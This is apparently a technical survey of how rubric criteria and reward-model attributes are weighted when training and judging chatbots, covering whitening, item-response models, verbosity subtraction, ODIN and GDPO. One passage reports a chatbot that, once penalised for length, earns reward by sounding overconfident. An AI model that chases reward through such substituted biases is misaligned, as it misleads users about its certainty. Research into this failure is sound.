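The example rubric in *Many Voices, One Reward* shows how hard it is to tell whether overlapping criteria give a point extra weight because it is important or by accident. The question asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. Of the nine criteria, one rewards an answer for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another for acknowledging that the request is too broad. Together they have 24% of the weight, compared with 14% if the rubric had only one of them. The higher weight may be right, since the breadth of the question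 is its main difficulty. Two other criteria both penalize unsupported or excessive generalisation and together have 20%, which is harder to justify.

The system's treatment of exact copies also contradicts the argument for keeping repetition. If two roles write the same criterion word for word, the system keeps the first copy at its original weight and deletes the second. A requirement therefore has less influence when two roles word it identically than when they word it differently. Adding up the weights would treat both cases alike and let whoever is responsible for the rubric see the total and change it.

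## Generating criteria for a model judge and weighting them by correlation

Nobody can check every rubric for duplicates if a language model writes a new one for each question. Shen and colleagues try to automate this work with recursive rubric decomposition, the method mentioned earlier that splits, filters and reweights criteria. The method made a model judge more accurate in their own tests, but two teams that rebuilt the whole method found little or no benefit on other benchmarks.

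### From eight sample answers to about twenty criteria

The method starts with a question and eight sample answers, four from OpenAI's GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

1. A language model reads the question and the answers, then proposes a list of yes-or-no criteria.
2. A judge checks every answer against every criterion. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
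3. One filter rejects any new criterion that favours an answer from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over one from GPT-4o. Such a criterion probably points in the wrong direction.
4. Another filter rejects any new criterion that overlaps with an existing one or contradicts it.
5. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. The method then sets the weights.

The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 in three rounds on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

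The method splits criteria that most sample answers meet, because those criteria do little to tell the answers apart. But the sample answers come from strong models, so the method splits basic requirements that strong models nearly always meet and a weaker model may fail.

Splitting can also change what the rubric rewards. One user asked for a sales email about a website-speed service, as short as possible. The first rubric had seven criteria, one of which was a 100-word limit. With equal weights, brevity had 14% of the total. The final rubric had thirty criteria and only one concerned brevity, so its share fell to 3%. Many of the others rewarded more content, such as a case study, industry statistics, an analogy and a free audit, so an email that met them all could hardly be short.

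The overlap filter is a prompt that tells a language model to count a new criterion as overlapping if it has the same intent as an existing one, if it is a narrower or broader version of the existing one, or if the existing one covers at least 70% of the new one's meaning. The model judges this percentage by impression, without calculating it. The prompt tells the model to compare meanings, so "be concise" overlaps with "avoid unnecessary verbosity".

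The filter misses some duplicates. Two of the 30 email criteria reward saying that a faster site ranks higher in search results. A rubric for an essay about monkeys has 33 criteria, including two on how monkeys support biodiversity and two on how they inspire art.

The filter may also reject criteria worth keeping. A program that passes its tests must compile, so a model following the rule against keeping both narrower and broader versions of a criterion could delete either the compilation check or the test check, although they reward different achievements. Every criterion produced by splitting is a narrower version of its parent, so it can pass the filter only if the parent is removed, but the published algorithm has no explicit step for doing this.

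The filter for direction has a similar weakness. People sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer because it is shorter or more cautious, so Shen and colleagues recommend switching the filter off where these qualities matter.

### A bound on wrong verdicts

To justify the weights, Shen and colleagues treat each criterion as a voter that helps decide which of two answers people prefer. Criterion k has an edge, μₖ, which measures how far its votes lean towards the right answer on average. If it always votes and is right 60% of the time, its edge is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The rest of its vote is error, and the matrix Σ contains the variances and covariances of the errors. If every edge is positive, then

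probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

The term wᵀμ is the weighted sum of the edges, w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …, so it measures how strongly the criteria together favor the right answer. The term wᵀΣw is the variance of their combined error. It grows when the criteria tend to be wrong in the same way, because their errors don't cancel. A good set of weights therefore makes the ratio as large as possible.

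Suppose m criteria have equal weights and the same edge μ, and their errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ. The ratio is then μ²/σ² multiplied by the effective number of criteria, m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Adding criteria whose errors correlate therefore soon stops lowering the bound by much.

The bound is too loose to predict how often a real judge will err. With twenty independent criteria that are each right 60% of the time, the upper limit on the total's error rate is 67%, which is higher than the 50% expected from guessing. A majority vote of those criteria would be wrong about 19% of the time. The ratio is still useful for comparing sets of weights.

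### Whitened weights

The weights that maximise the ratio are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Finding μ requires knowing which answers people prefer, and the method has no such labels. If one assumes that every criterion has the same edge, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. These are inverse-covariance weights. Shen and colleagues instead use

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)**1**

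The matrix Σ^(−1/2) gives Σ⁻¹ when squared. Multiplying the scores by it is called whitening, because the new scores are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The formula gives these new scores equal weight.

In the essay example, clarity and readability correlate at 0.9, and accuracy correlates with neither. If accuracy has a weight of 1, whitening gives clarity and readability weights of 1/√1.9 ≈ 0.73 each, and inverse-covariance weighting gives them 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 each.

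| Weights | Clarity | Readability | Accuracy | Pair's nominal weight | Pair's effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 79% |
| Whitened | 30% | 30% | 41% | 59% | 67% |
| Inverse-covariance | 26% | 26% | 49% | 51% | 51% |

Whitening removes only part of the double counting. After whitening, each of the three criteria accounts for exactly a third of the variation in totals, so the two prose criteria, clarity and readability, still account for two thirds. If these two were perfect copies, whitening would still give the pair 59% of the nominal weight. With inverse-covariance weights, the pair's share would approach 50% as the correlation approached 1.

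The total whitened weight of a group of perfect copies grows with the square root of their number. Four copies of a clarity criterion alongside one accuracy criterion would get 67% of the total weight, compared with 80% under equal weights.

A different problem with inverse-covariance weights is that they can be negative. In the university ranking where reputation correlates at 0.6 with both research and teaching, the weights are −1/3 for reputation and 2/3 for each of the others, the same weights that made the three equally important. Reputation overlaps so much with research and teaching that subtracting some of it removes more error than useful information. With a negative weight in a rubric, an answer would lose points for meeting a criterion, and a model trained on the scores could learn to fail that criterion.

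Whitening gives reputation a weight of 15% and research and teaching 42% each. The method is supposed to use no negative weights, but whitening only makes them less likely. If reputation correlated at 0.7 with both research and teaching, its whitened weight would be −41%.

Shen and colleagues defend whitening as the safest choice when the edges are unknown. They prove that if the edges are still non-negative after whitening, equal weights on the whitened scores have the best worst case. But the guarantee is weak, because with m criteria it ensures only 1/m of the best possible ratio, or 5% with twenty criteria.

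In the essay example, whitened weights are ideal only if clarity and readability each have an edge 38% larger than accuracy's. That is an odd assumption for two near-duplicates, but being wrong about it makes little difference here. If all three edges are equal, the ratio (in units of μ²) is 2.00 with whitened weights, 2.05 with inverse-covariance weights and 1.88 with equal weights.

### Criteria that agree because they are right

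A more serious problem is that the bound concerns correlated errors, while the method estimates Σ from scores without knowing which answers are better. Those scores also correlate when criteria rightly agree. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one,

covariance of two criteria's votes = covariance of their errors + μᵢμⱼ

The last term is agreement that comes from being right, and whitening penalizes it just as it penalizes shared mistakes.

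Suppose three criteria make independent errors. Two of them are right 90% of the time and the third is right 60% of the time. The votes of the two good criteria correlate at 0.64, and each correlates with the weak one at 0.16. Whitening the votes gives the good criteria 31% of the weight each and the weak one 38%, whereas the weights that maximise the signal-to-noise ratio are about 48%, 48% and 4%.

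Criteria probably often agree because each measures quality accurately. In Asthana and colleagues' study of AI research agents, the consultants' average marks correlated at 0.80 with the share of automatic checks that a report passed. People and software are unlikely to make many of the same mistakes, so most of this agreement presumably reflects the quality of the reports.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat correlation in nearly the opposite way. They regard criteria as questions in a test, all of which measure one underlying quality, z:

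probability of meeting criterion j = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

F is an S-shaped curve, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. The method finds the value of z that best explains an answer's pattern of passes and failures. A criterion that closely follows the shared quality has high discrimination and more influence on the estimate.

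This suits criteria that agree because they are right. But the model assumes that, among answers of equal quality, meeting one criterion is independent of meeting another. Two paraphrases of one criterion violate that assumption, and the model would count them as separate evidence. So whitening can lower the weight of good criteria because they agree, while the test model can raise the weight of duplicates for the same reason. Choosing between the two methods requires either some answers that people have already compared or someone to read the criteria.

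When Yazdani and colleagues trained a small model with their scores, it met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than when trained with ordinary rubric points. They also tried judging only the criteria that their model predicted would be most informative. With half the usual number of judgements, the result was within 0.1 points of ordinary training with every criterion. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily change in a repeat run.

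### Estimating a covariance from eight answers

Even if all the correlation came from shared errors, the method would need enough answers to measure it. The covariance depends on which answers are scored, so Shen and colleagues are mistaken to call it an intrinsic property of the rubric. The same clarity and readability criteria correlated at 0.9 on ordinary essays and at 0.09 on edited ones.

The small number of answers is a bigger practical difficulty. Each question has its own rubric of about twenty criteria, but the method generates only eight sample answers. A covariance matrix for twenty criteria estimated from eight answers has no inverse, so Σ^(−1/2) doesn't exist either. The same thing happens if all the answers, or none of them, meet some criterion. The paper proves that the weights are stable when the estimate is close enough to the true matrix and the true matrix has an inverse.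 It doesn't specify how many answers the experiments used for the estimate, or how they handled a matrix with no inverse.

A developer could generate more answers, or add a small constant to each variance so that the covariance matrix has an inverse. A larger constant makes the weights more equal. Without such a correction, correlations from small samples are very unreliable. Even with ordinary graded scores, a sample of eight could easily give an estimate anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9 when the true correlation is 0.5.

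Whitening also changes weights for reasons unrelated to overlap. If two yes-or-no criteria don't correlate, each gets a weight of one divided by its standard deviation. A criterion that one in eight answers meets therefore gets about 1.5 times the weight of a criterion that half the answers meet.

*MatrixReward* (2026) uses a simpler formula that needs no inverse. It measures how often each answer beats the others on each criterion, and then sets

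weight of criterion k ∝ σₖ × Σ(1 − ρₖₗ)

Here σₖ is the spread of the results on criterion k, ρₖₗ is its correlation with criterion l, and the sum runs over all the other criteria. The weights cannot be negative. In the essay example, the pair gets 52% of the weight, close to what the designer wanted.

But the discount almost disappears in a long rubric. If two criteria out of twenty correlate at 0.9 and no other pair correlates, the sum is 18.1 for each of the two and 19 for each of the rest. The two correlated criteria lose only 5% of their weight, compared with 27% under whitening. *MatrixReward* also notes that such weights don't reflect how important a criterion is for the question.

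### Accuracy in the original tests

Shen and colleagues tested their method on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains about 10,200 pairs that people compared on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each wrote criteria and acted as judge. The table shows how often the judge chose the better answer.

| Criteria and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
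|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Decomposed, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Decomposed, model-chosen weights | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Decomposed, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, whitened weights beat model-chosen weights by 0.9 percentage points, or about three pairs. This lead is within the noise, because even if the two methods disagreed on only those three pairs, chance would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. Whitened weights beat equal weights by 3.3 points, or about twelve pairs, which would be convincing only if those two methods disagreed on fewer than about 37 pairs.

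PPE gives better evidence because it is much larger. Whitened weights beat equal weights there by 2.5 points with GPT-4o, or about 255 pairs, which is too many to be due to chance. They also came first in all four columns.

Ties may account for some of this advantage. Equal weights on yes-or-no criteria produce many ties, while whitened weights produce few. Ties probably counted as mistakes here too, since the accuracy of 42.9% is worse than guessing. Comparing whitened weights with random unequal ones would show how much of the gain comes from breaking ties.

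GPT-4o's largest gain on JudgeBench came from seeing sample answers, which raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 66.8% before any splitting, filtering or reweighting. The source of the answers also mattered. When they all came from GPT-4o, accuracy with whitened weights was 62.3%, a loss of 11 of the 17.7 points gained over using no rubric.

Most JudgeBench questions have right answers, and Gemini may have supplied some that GPT-4o didn't know. The instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, but they also recommend including the fact to be checked in the criterion, for example that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. Showing the same sample answers to a judge without a rubric would be a useful control.

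The results also depended on when the splitting stopped.

| Rejections before stopping | Equal weights | Model-chosen weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.6% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| 15 | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 66.3% | 67.1% | 73.1% |

Shen and colleagues argue that stopping later adds more correlated criteria, which reduce accuracy with the other weights but not with the whitened ones. The last row fits that explanation. But accuracy with equal weights falls, rises and falls again, so much of the variation is probably noise. Fifteen was also the best threshold for all three sets of weights on the benchmark used for the headline result, so that result is slightly inflated.

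### Two attempts to rebuild the method

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, rebuilt the method from the original paper because no code was available. They tested it on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because superficial features often mislead judges. With the rebuilt method, the judge was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% when it wrote its own criteria from the question alone and 55.2% with no criteria. The 1.4-point gap between the method and the judge's own criteria is within the noise, but the test did not reproduce the large improvement over simple criteria. With criteria written by people, the same judge reached 83.1%.

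The rebuilt rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria, about half as many as in the original JudgeBench test. Building them took a lot of computation, because each question needed about 12 requests to split criteria and 238 judgements of sample answers before the judge could compare the two answers of interest.

Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which learns about a thousand reusable criteria and their weights from pairs in which one answer is labelled better. It reached 82.8% accuracy with six criteria per question. Removing its penalty for similar criteria reduced accuracy by 1.7 points, while replacing the learned weights with equal ones reduced it by 18.5. Using only the criterion with the highest weight still gave 81.5%, so finding that criterion contributed far more to this system's accuracy than preventing overlap did.

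*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from applying Shen's method to 3,785 comparisons of computer code. A judge without a rubric agreed with people 60.4% of the time. With decomposed criteria, it agreed 55.0% using model-chosen weights and 51.6% using whitened weights.

Ties may have lowered the accuracy of the whitened weights. People could call two programs equally good, but two programs' totals are almost never exactly equal when computed with whitened weights. Accuracy rose to 61.8% when the judge compared the two programs directly on each criterion. That version also had a language model weigh the results instead of adding them, so either change could explain the gain.

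### Weighting by judged importance

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, object that whitening ignores how important each criterion is. In their example, a question asks for the capital of France, and with equal weights a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing can score higher than a plain correct one. Whitening would not reliably prevent this, because headings and friendly closings may not be correlated.

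Their alternative is to show a language model two criteria at a time and ask which should carry more weight for the question. They show each pair in both orders and count a preference only if it is the same both times. The preferred criterion should then have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number such as 2. If the model has no consistent preference, the two should have equal weights.

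These ratios form a matrix, and its principal eigenvector gives the weights. If the ratios are consistent, the weights reproduce them exactly. No weights can do this if the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so the method measures the inconsistency and repeats every pairwise comparison if it is too high.

If a model ranks accuracy above clarity and readability and ranks those two equally, setting α to 2 gives accuracy 50% of the weight and the other two 25% each. This removes the double counting only because α happens to equal the number of duplicates. With four duplicates, accuracy would get only 33%. The instructions do tell the model to rank duplicates below unique requirements, so the method takes some account of overlap.

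Yang and colleagues compared the weights on six benchmarks, keeping the criteria and the pass-or-fail results the same, which makes this a cleaner test of the weights than the original one. They counted a tie as half a point.

| Benchmark | Equal | Whitened | Judged importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
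| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 73.0% | 74.7% | 75.7% |

Whitened weights beat equal weights on every benchmark, which is good evidence that they help a little. On JudgeBench the gain was only 1.0 point, compared with 3.3 in the original test. The smaller gain is consistent with tie-breaking having inflated the original one, though the criteria and the judge also differed. Having a model sort criteria into a few levels of importance did about as well as whitening, averaging 74.5%.

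Judged importance ranked first throughout, but Yang and colleagues chose α and the limit on inconsistency separately for each benchmark, which favours their method. The choice of α probably doesn't fully explain its lead, because every value they tried from 2 upwards gave a higher average than whitening on the four benchmarks they checked. The method is also slow for long rubrics, since twenty criteria require 380 questions to the model, or 760 if it has to repeat the comparisons.

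The two kinds of weights measure different things, so a developer might combine them. The formula Σ⁻¹μ can include both, since Σ accounts for correlations between criteria and judged importance could serve as a rough guess at μ. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this combination.

### Using the scores to train models

Shen and colleagues also used their rubrics to train two small models on 4,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. During training, the reward for Qwen3-4B rose by 150% to 160% with their rubrics and by 10% to 20% with earlier kinds. These percentages are not comparable, because each version of the model was scored on a different rubric. A model that starts with 80% of the available points can improve by at most 25%, while one that starts with 30% can more than triple its score. Decomposition favours criteria that few sample answers meet,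 so scores on Shen and colleagues' rubrics probably started low.

Separate benchmarks give a better comparison. BiGGen Bench covers general tasks, and HealthBench-Hard consists of difficult medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward used in training | Qwen, BiGGen | Llama 3.1 8B, BiGGen | Qwen, HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
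| Criteria written with sample answers | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| Decomposed, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Decomposed, model-chosen weights | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| Decomposed, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Whitened weights scored between 1.5 and 2.5 points higher than equal weights. The paper doesn't estimate how much scores vary between training runs, but Yang and colleagues found similar results in three other training runs. On BiGGen Bench, whitened weights beat equal weights by 2.8, 0.7 and 1.4 points. On Arena-Hard, one of the three models did slightly worse with whitened weights.

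Weighting criteria by judged importance beat whitening for all three models on both of these benchmarks. However, GPT-4.1 both chose the importance weights and judged the finished models, so some of the advantage may come from training the models to suit GPT-4.1's preferences.

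## Reward models that split quality into named attributes

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of computation, so many developers train one model, called a reward model, to score any answer. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

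Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A single score doesn't show which qualities it reflects. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, imagine a reward model that bases 40% of a score on helpfulness and 60% on length. A developer who could see that split could correct it. Some reward models therefore score each answer on several named attributes and then combine the scores. The attributes can overlap, like the criteria in a rubric.

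### Five ratings for each answer

NVIDIA released a widely used set of attribute ratings with the paper *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). About 1,000 people rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best. The final dataset has 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts.

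The paper gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, but not the correlations among the other four. The table also includes the team's earlier dataset, HelpSteer, and how well annotators agreed in the new one.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
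| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The newer answers came from stronger models, and nearly all were coherent. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy therefore mattered more to how helpful an answer seemed.

Helpfulness and correctness are nearly redundant in HelpSteer2. Their correlation is 0.943, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 uncorrelated scores. If single annotators agree at 0.79, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three a reliability of about 0.92. Ratings of the two attributes by separate groups of people should then correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. The actual correlation is higher, so some of it probably comes from the same people giving both ratings, as it did with the essay markers.

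To train chatbots, the team combined three of the reward model's outputs:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

In the human ratings, an answer that is one point lower on correctness is also about 0.94 points lower on helpfulness, on average. Its goodness therefore falls by about 1.4 points, although the formula gives correctness a weight of only 0.8. Coherence has 24% of the nominal weight, but its effective weight is only 9% if it correlates with correctness at about 0.5, as it does with helpfulness. This is partly because coherence scores vary half as much as the others.

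Whether this is double counting depends on what the weights were for. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected answers on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. For prediction, the division of weight between two attributes that nearly duplicate each other hardly matters. But a developer who read the formula as a list of priorities would think coherence mattered much more than it did.

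Later that year, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% on RewardBench and the five-attribute model 92.4%. The gap is too small to show that the extra attributes did harm, but they evidently didn't help the model pick the better answer. They remain useful for explaining a score or letting someone change the weights.

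### Subtracting verbosity from every attribute

Wang, Xiong and colleagues called their own reward model ArmoRM. It predicts 19 attributes, taken from eight datasets, and most of them correlated strongly with its verbosity score. Any weighted sum of them would therefore favour long answers, even if verbosity itself had no weight. To prevent this, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute:

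adjusted attribute i = attribute i − λᵢ × verbosity

ArmoRM sets each λᵢ so that the adjusted attribute has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. It uses Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. With ordinary correlation, λᵢ would be the covariance of the attribute and verbosity divided by the variance of verbosity. A small network then takes the prompt as input and gives the adjusted attributes weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can thus get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is about algebra.

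Suppose all scores are standardised, and verbosity correlates at 0.6 with helpfulness and 0.2 with safety, so those are the two values of λ. A long answer and a short one get these scores:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Adjusted helpfulness | Adjusted safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.1 | 1.2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9 |
| Short answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

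If the prompt is about cooking and helpfulness gets 90% of the weight, the short answer wins, 0.75 to 0.18. Without the adjustment, the long answer would have won, 1.02 to 0.47. If the prompt is about drug doses and safety gets 80% of the weight, the long answer wins even after the adjustment, 0.74 to 0.40.

The attributes keep their names, but their meanings change slightly. Adjusted helpfulness measures how helpful an answer is compared with what one would expect from its verbosity. The method removes only each attribute's correlation with verbosity, so the attributes can still duplicate one another. If helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.9 and each correlates at 0.6 with verbosity, they still correlate at 0.84 after the adjustment.

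ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the simpler reward model it was built from. ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and used different weights for each prompt, so the higher score doesn't show that the adjustment helped.

### When longer answers really are better

Subtracting verbosity removes the correlation whatever its cause. Some of the correlation may come from raters being impressed by length, and some from long answers containing more of what the user needed. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that the right correlation may not be zero, since people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them.

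Using one λ for every prompt causes a further problem. Suppose half of all prompts ask for detailed explanations, and on these an answer's true helpfulness rises by 0.8 for each unit of verbosity. The other half ask for simple facts, and verbosity makes no difference. If verbosity varies equally in both halves, the average slope is 0.4, so λ is 0.4. The subtraction brings the correlation over all prompts to zero, but a detailed explanation now gets only half the credit it deserves for its detail, and an answer to a factual question loses 0.4 for each extra unit of verbosity.

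The value of λ also depends on the reference data. Verbosity hardly correlates with helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so a λ calculated from them would be about 0.06 on standardised scores and would barely change the scores.

### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, dealt with length while training the reward model. Their model has two outputs, quality and length, and the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. Training also minimises two penalties:

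length penalty = |correlation of quality output with length| − correlation of length output with length

orthogonality penalty = |w_Q · w_L|

Here w_Q and w_L are the lists of weights that turn the network's internal description of an answer into the quality and length outputs. The length penalty pushes everything that tracks length into the length output. The orthogonality penalty keeps the two lists at right angles, so the outputs draw on different features. Developers then discard the length output and train the chatbot on the quality output alone.

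The correlation between the quality output and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a small study, eight students generally preferred answers from chatbots trained this way over similarly long answers from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model.

Accuracy changed more when Chen and colleagues split the test pairs by length:

| Reward model | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
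|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. From these figures, the ordinary model must have chosen the longer answer about 78% of the time, and ODIN about 73%. ODIN still favours longer answers more often than people do, even though its correlation with length is almost zero. This is probably because the correlation is measured across answers to many different questions, while both answers in a pair respond to the same question. A chatbot in training also learns by comparing answers to the same question, so it would be better to target the correlation within questions.

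ODIN's length output has a clear meaning, but its "quality" output combines everything else that predicts people's preferences. This includes correctness, tone and formatting, which the method does not separate.

### What replaces length

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias may push a chatbot towards another. They say the methods at risk include verbosity subtraction and separate outputs. These methods remove a correlation from a fixed set of answers, but a chatbot in training writes new answers, in which the features may be related differently. If raters also like a confident tone, a chatbot that can no longer earn a higher reward by writing longer answers may earn it by sounding confident.

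In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained with a reward that fell as answers got longer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training.

The penalty clearly caused the change, though perhaps more directly than Lamparth and colleagues suggest, since a model forced to be brief may leave out caveats and working. The experiment also used a plain length penalty, so it doesn't show that ArmoRM or ODIN would have the same effect.

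The paper's stronger, more general result is a proof that scores on a fixed test set cannot show whether a method removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published methods it reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened. It recommends checking the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the answers that a chatbot writes after training.

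Some researchers don't treat correlated attributes as a fault. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines an overall preference score with separate attribute scores, and its theory assumes that these scores rise together because better answers tend to improve in several ways at once. This assumption is reasonable for predicting preferences, but it doesn't help a developer decide how much weight to give each attribute.

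### Principal directions of preference

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the attributes from the data. A reward model typically turns an answer into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. Each list of weights is a direction, and answers further along it score higher.

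1. For each of about 550,000 pairs, the method subtracts the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's.
2. Principal components analysis turns these differences into a series of directions, starting with the one along which they vary most.
3. Each direction becomes a separate reward. A small model with 2,048 numbers per answer gives 2,048 rewards, of which the main experiments used 100.
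4. For a new user, the method tests each reward on a few of the user's own choices and gives more weight to those that predict them well.

The rewards are uncorrelated across the training pairs, which is a much stronger condition than ArmoRM's. However, the order of the directions depends on how much the data varies along each one, which may not reflect its importance. Principal-component weights for country indices have the same problem.

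On a test of five specific preferences, such as humour and scientific rigour, one base model's accuracy rose from 71% with a single reward to 90% with 100 principal directions whose weights were adapted to each user. With the same adaptation, 100 random directions reached 85%. Most of the gain therefore came from adapting the weights, and only about a quarter from choosing principal directions.

The directions are also hard to name because a single direction can do well on several attributes. In the smaller model, the tenth direction was among the best for both user-friendliness and humour, and the thirteenth was the best for both storytelling and creative language. In the larger model, the first direction was the best for chat, safety, reasoning and scientific rigour. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine the directions individually. A developer could tell a user that direction 10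 has a weight of 0.2 but could not explain what that means.

Luo and colleagues also compared the weights that different preferences gave to the directions. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for creative language, and they suggest that some attributes may therefore be redundant. The correlation is a reason to check whether the definitions overlap, but it doesn't prove that they do, since a story can be well told without being funny.

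### Normalising each reward separately

Developers who train chatbots on several rewards also have to decide how to put them on a common scale. A popular training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

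Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this discards information. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer passes both, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂) / (standard deviation of r₂) + …

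An answer that passes both checks now gets 1.41, and one that passes a single check gets 0.71. (A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch.)

GDPO scales the rewards to have equal spread within each group but doesn't adjust for correlations between them. Suppose the rewards are clarity, readability and accuracy, and answer A passes the first two while answer B passes only accuracy. A's advantage is 0.71 + 0.71 − 0.71 = 0.71, so training favours A. This larger advantage for passing two checks is justified only if the checks measure different things. With a single reward for prose, the two answers would tie at 0.

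GDPO keeps each named reward separate. In five training runs on calling software tools, a small model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format more often with GDPO. Other researchers have since used GDPO, for example to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

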